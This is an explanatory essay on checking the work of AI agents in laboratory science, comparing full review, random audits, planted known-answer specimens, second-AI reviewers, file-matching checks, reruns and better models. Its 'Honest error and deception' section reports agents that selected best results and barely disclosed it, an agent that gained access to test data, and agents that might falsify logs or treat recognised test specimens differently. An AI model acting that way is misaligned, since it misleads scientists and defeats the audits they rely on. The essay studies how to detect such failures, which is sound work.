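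A better display of an agent's work may not make people more accurate at checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that uses a computer to answer questions. When people saw the usual list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

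### What evidence there is for each proposal

Researchers have proposed many other ways to oversee agents, but much of the evidence for them comes from outside laboratory measurement or from measurements made without agents.

| Proposal | Source of the evidence | Laboratory measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every result | Pathologists with AI advice, and an engineer checking instructions for a robot | Yes for the pathologists, no for the engineer |
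| Random audits | Sampling theory, and corrected counts of plankton and other objects | Partly, but without agents |
| Hidden specimens with known answers | Planted peptides in protein searches | Yes, but without agents |
| Comparison of the report with the files | Agents' papers on computational problems | No |
| Independent reruns | Agents analysing microscope images and patient records | Yes for the images |
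| A second AI as reviewer | Planted errors in agents' research, and AI scoring of image analyses | Partly |
| Better models | Image analysis, robot instructions and physics problems | Partly |

### Reviewing every result

Reviewing everything makes sense when an agent produces only a few results and a mistake would be serious. AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington state, combines this kind of review with automatic checks. Its agents turn a chemist's plain-English request into instructions for a robot that fills, heats and stirs vials (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, *AutoLabs*, 2026). PNNL (2026) says such automation allows 5 to 10 times as many experiments as people could practically do by hand.

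One test request shows how a silent error can enter before any measurement. It called for ethylene carbonate, a compound used in batteries, supplied as a 1% solution. The weaker language models treated the solution as pure. A vial that should contain 1 microlitre of ethylene carbonate needs 100 microlitres of this solution. A model that makes the mistake adds only 1 microlitre, a hundredth of the intended amount, and the robot would run normally with either instruction.

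AutoLabs has a language model check the instructions before the user sees them. In a "guided" check, the model goes through a list of common faults, such as wrong units or missing delays, one at a time. In an "unguided" check, it looks for any kind of mistake, up to five times. Guided checks did more to get the steps right. Unguided checks reduced the error in chemical amounts by 37% in the simplest configuration and by more than half in the others, but they also tended to add unnecessary steps. Part of this reduction in error is probably because the model that ran the unguided checks was better at reasoning than some of the models whose work it checked.

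In an interview in *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Panapitiya says the checking can continue until the system is confident that no errors remain. But a model that misinterprets the 1% solution could repeat the error while checking and become confident in a wrong answer.

Panapitiya and colleagues also tested how human input affected the system's results. Three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemical experiments answered the system's questions but did not correct its mistakes. On the easier experiments, the results were worse than when the system received only a standard instruction to use its best judgment. An engineer who knew the robot well could correct mistakes and improved most of the results considerably. But the engineer overlooked a missing stirring command in one experiment, and caps and stirring speeds assigned to the wrong plates in another.

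A program can easily check these details against a list, while someone concentrating on the chemicals might well miss them. Dividing the work that way is sensible, but a test with one expert is weak evidence for it. AutoLabs also prepares samples without measuring them, and the team physically ran only two of the five test experiments. We therefore can't tell from its results whether a reviewer would notice that software had merged half of the nuclei in an image. The evidence from image analysis is discouraging, because the process scores that an AI judge gave the agents in BIABench poorly predicted whether their results were correct.

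### Random audits

A laboratory that cannot check everything can thoroughly check a random sample of its analyses. If 5% of analyses are wrong, the chance that n random checks include none of them is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the laboratory needs at least 59 checks for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong analysis. The rule of three approximates this number as 3/0.05 = 60.

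The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error they meet. If they recognise only half, each check has a 2.5% chance of finding an error instead of 5%, and the laboratory needs 119 checks instead of 59. At two hours each, even 59 checks take about three weeks of full-time work. If 50 of 1,000 analyses are wrong, 59 random checks would typically find three of the errors and miss the other 47. This kind of audit is therefore much better for learning whether an agent is reliable enough to use than for correcting its results.

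A person needs far fewer checks to discover a fault that recurs throughout a pipeline's results. Suppose an agent writes a single script for a drug study, and the script merges so many nuclei that the count is clearly too low in 60% of the treated fields. Four treated fields chosen at random will include at least one of these 97% of the time, because 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.97. Checking only control fields would not reveal the fault, so the person has to check a few fields in each condition. Measuring and correcting the fault takes a larger audit sample.

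Knowing which results share a script, a model version and a type of sample therefore helps reviewers choose what to check. If 1,000 results come from ten scripts, a few checks per condition for each script will expose most of the large repeated faults. If the agent writes new code for every analysis, each analysis can fail in its own way, so reviewers need the larger number of checks.

### Specimens with known answers

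Another approach is to mix specimens with known answers into the real ones without telling the agent which they are. Ten carefully counted images among 200 would show how far off the agent's counts are, including any error from its choice of program or settings. The laboratory can reuse the images to test the next agent, as long as that agent can't access the answers. In tests of software that identifies proteins, planted peptides revealed error rates well above the 1% the programs reported.

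The specimens must resemble the real samples in every condition. A pipeline that fails only on crowded, treated cells would do well on ten images of healthy, well-spaced ones. An agent might also treat the specimens differently if their file names or image settings stand out, even without intending to cheat. For example, it could choose one brightness threshold for the old reference images and another for the new images.

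Planted errors can test the human reviewer too. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a batch of analyses, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 6 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer found about 60% of the real errors too, so the batch contained about 10 and about 4 remain. Real errors are often harder to find, because people can only plant errors they can think of, so more than 4 could well remain.

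### A second AI as reviewer

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every request, report and version of the code. Separate "audit agents" can then trace a claim back to the analysis behind it, rerun that analysis and answer a scientist's questions. In a test with planted errors, an audit agent working alone identified them with an F1 score of 96.5%. People who worked with an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as people who reviewed the work by hand.

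This is a strong argument for AI reviewers, but a large ratio can come from a low starting point. For example, a reviewer who goes from finding 1 of 50 planted errors to finding 14 still misses 36. Queen and colleagues were also testing their own system on mistakes they had inserted. More convincingly, their audit agents also found a real fault, in which the research agent had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team went back to an earlier saved version, blocked that access and repeated the affected work.

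Tracing a claim through the records works well for finding mistakes made between the data and the conclusion, but it can't reveal mistakes in the data themselves. If Cellpose merged the nuclei and the agent then calculated everything correctly from the merged outlines, every number would match the record. The reviewing agent would need to check the images, preferably with a different segmentation program.

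The verdict can also depend on which AI does the reviewing. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge assess the integrity of 30 research papers written by AI agents. A second judge, based on another company's model, assessed the same papers with the same questions and passed twice as many.

### Comparing the report with the files

Ordinary software can check whether an agent's report matches the files it produced. In one of the failed BIABench runs, the report gave 1,609 nuclei, but the delivered table contained 266. A program that counted the rows would have caught this. The same program would have missed the error in the run that reported 1.2 puncta per nucleus instead of 36, because that report matched its table.

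Checking reported numbers against the agent's files is harder when a report contains many numbers and the files contain thousands of results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues manually traced 256 numbers from 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper stated. A check that simply searched the files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of these.

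Chance matches can make such a search nearly useless. There are 900 three-digit numbers. If an agent's files contain 5,000 three-digit values, each equally likely to be any of these, the chance that a particular number is missing is (1 − 1/900)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.4%, so an invented number would almost always match something.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also checks whether the words around each number refer to the right result. The program runs the same test on nearby decoy values to judge whether a match stands out. It certified about a quarter of the numbers it examined, 85 in all, and people confirmed 78 of those (92%). People could also trace more than half of the numbers it did not certify, so a failed check is a reason for someone to look but only weak evidence that a number is wrong. A language model given the same task confirmed more of the correct numbers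 but accepted about three times as many that came from the wrong source.

### Honest error and deception

An agent can report a wrong number without trying to deceive anyone. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, only 21 of 135 papers passed the integrity check, and most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. The questions designed to catch overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, almost never detected any.

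Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe a study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result on each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. It is harder to say whether this was deception, but most of the reported improvement disappeared without the selection.

An agent that makes an honest mistake usually leaves an accurate record of what it did, so its logs are useful evidence. A deceptive agent could falsify its logs, or work more carefully on specimens that it recognised as tests. To guard against that, a laboratory needs records that the agent cannot edit and an audit sample that it cannot predict. Both take few resources and also help against honest errors. The failed image analyses in BIABench look like honest errors, so a laboratory can improve its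 measurements a great deal before it knows whether its agent might lie.

### Running the analysis again

Repeating an analysis takes little effort when an agent does it, and large differences between the runs are a clear warning. Agreement is less informative because an agent can make the same mistake every time, as happened with the 184 missing eyes in the hospital study. Rerunning the analysis with a different model and a different segmentation program is a better test than repeating it unchanged.

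Reruns can also produce disagreements that reviewers cannot settle. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same four research questions and reached opposing conclusions. Forty of the analyses then each went to three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics, who did not know that an AI had produced them. The reviewers judged analyses on both sides to be free of major errors. Any analyst, human or AI, has to choose between reasonable options many times, and those choices alone can change the answer. Someone who sees only one analysis cannot tell that another sound analysis reached the opposite conclusion.

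Physicists use blind analysis as a partial remedy, settling their method before they see the real result. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* recommends that agents develop their methods on simulated data and use the observed data only for the final test. A biology laboratory could adapt this by hiding the treatment labels on images while the agent chooses its settings, then freezing the script. This would prevent the agent from choosing settings because they give a striking drug effect, but the frozen script could still merge crowded cells.

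### Better models, and the mistakes people make

The problem may shrink by itself as models improve. In AutoLabs, switching to a model trained for reasoning reduced the error in chemical amounts by more than 80%, more than most of the checks did. Both models tested there are now well behind the leading ones.

Recent results in physics are more impressive. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33. Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer was correct in all of these cases.

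Mistakes in human answer keys seem to be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded six physics benchmarks found faulty material in all six, and that this material accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. An agent's error rate should therefore be compared with how often people get the same measurement wrong, rather than with perfection. For example, it would be unreasonable to choose a tired student who miscounts 8% of images over an agent that miscounts 3%.

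Laboratories that use the same AI agent can also share its errors, which then don't cancel when their results are averaged. Suppose 50 laboratories count cells by hand, each with its own bias, typically about 10% in either direction. These biases largely cancel in the average, leaving an error of around 1.4% (10%/√50). If all 50 use the same agent and it undercounts by 10%, the average is still 10% too low, and the agreement between the laboratories makes it look well established.

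Better models can also lead to more wrong results if people use them more. If the share of wrong analyses falls from 5% to 1% while the number of analyses rises from 100 to 1,000, the number of wrong ones doubles from 5 to 10. They also become harder to find, because a reviewer needs 299 random checks instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Strong models still make silent errors. On one physics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a relevant published paper instead of those given in the question. Chandra and colleagues caught the error because they had a reference answer, which a laboratory with new samples does not have.

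Mathematicians have a much better way to check an AI's work, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, however long it is and whoever wrote it. People mainly have to make sure that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Chandra and colleagues point out that agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, for which OpenAI released a formal proof.

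A computer can check part of a cell count in the same way. It can confirm that the table has 83 rows, that the averages follow from those rows and that the script ran as written. But checking the code can't establish whether the tissue contains 83 nuclei or 100. A more capable agent could do much of the remaining checking itself, for example by opening its own outlines and noticing merged nuclei, which CopilotJ failed to do. It would still need a trustworthy reference to find out whether its judgment of the images was right.
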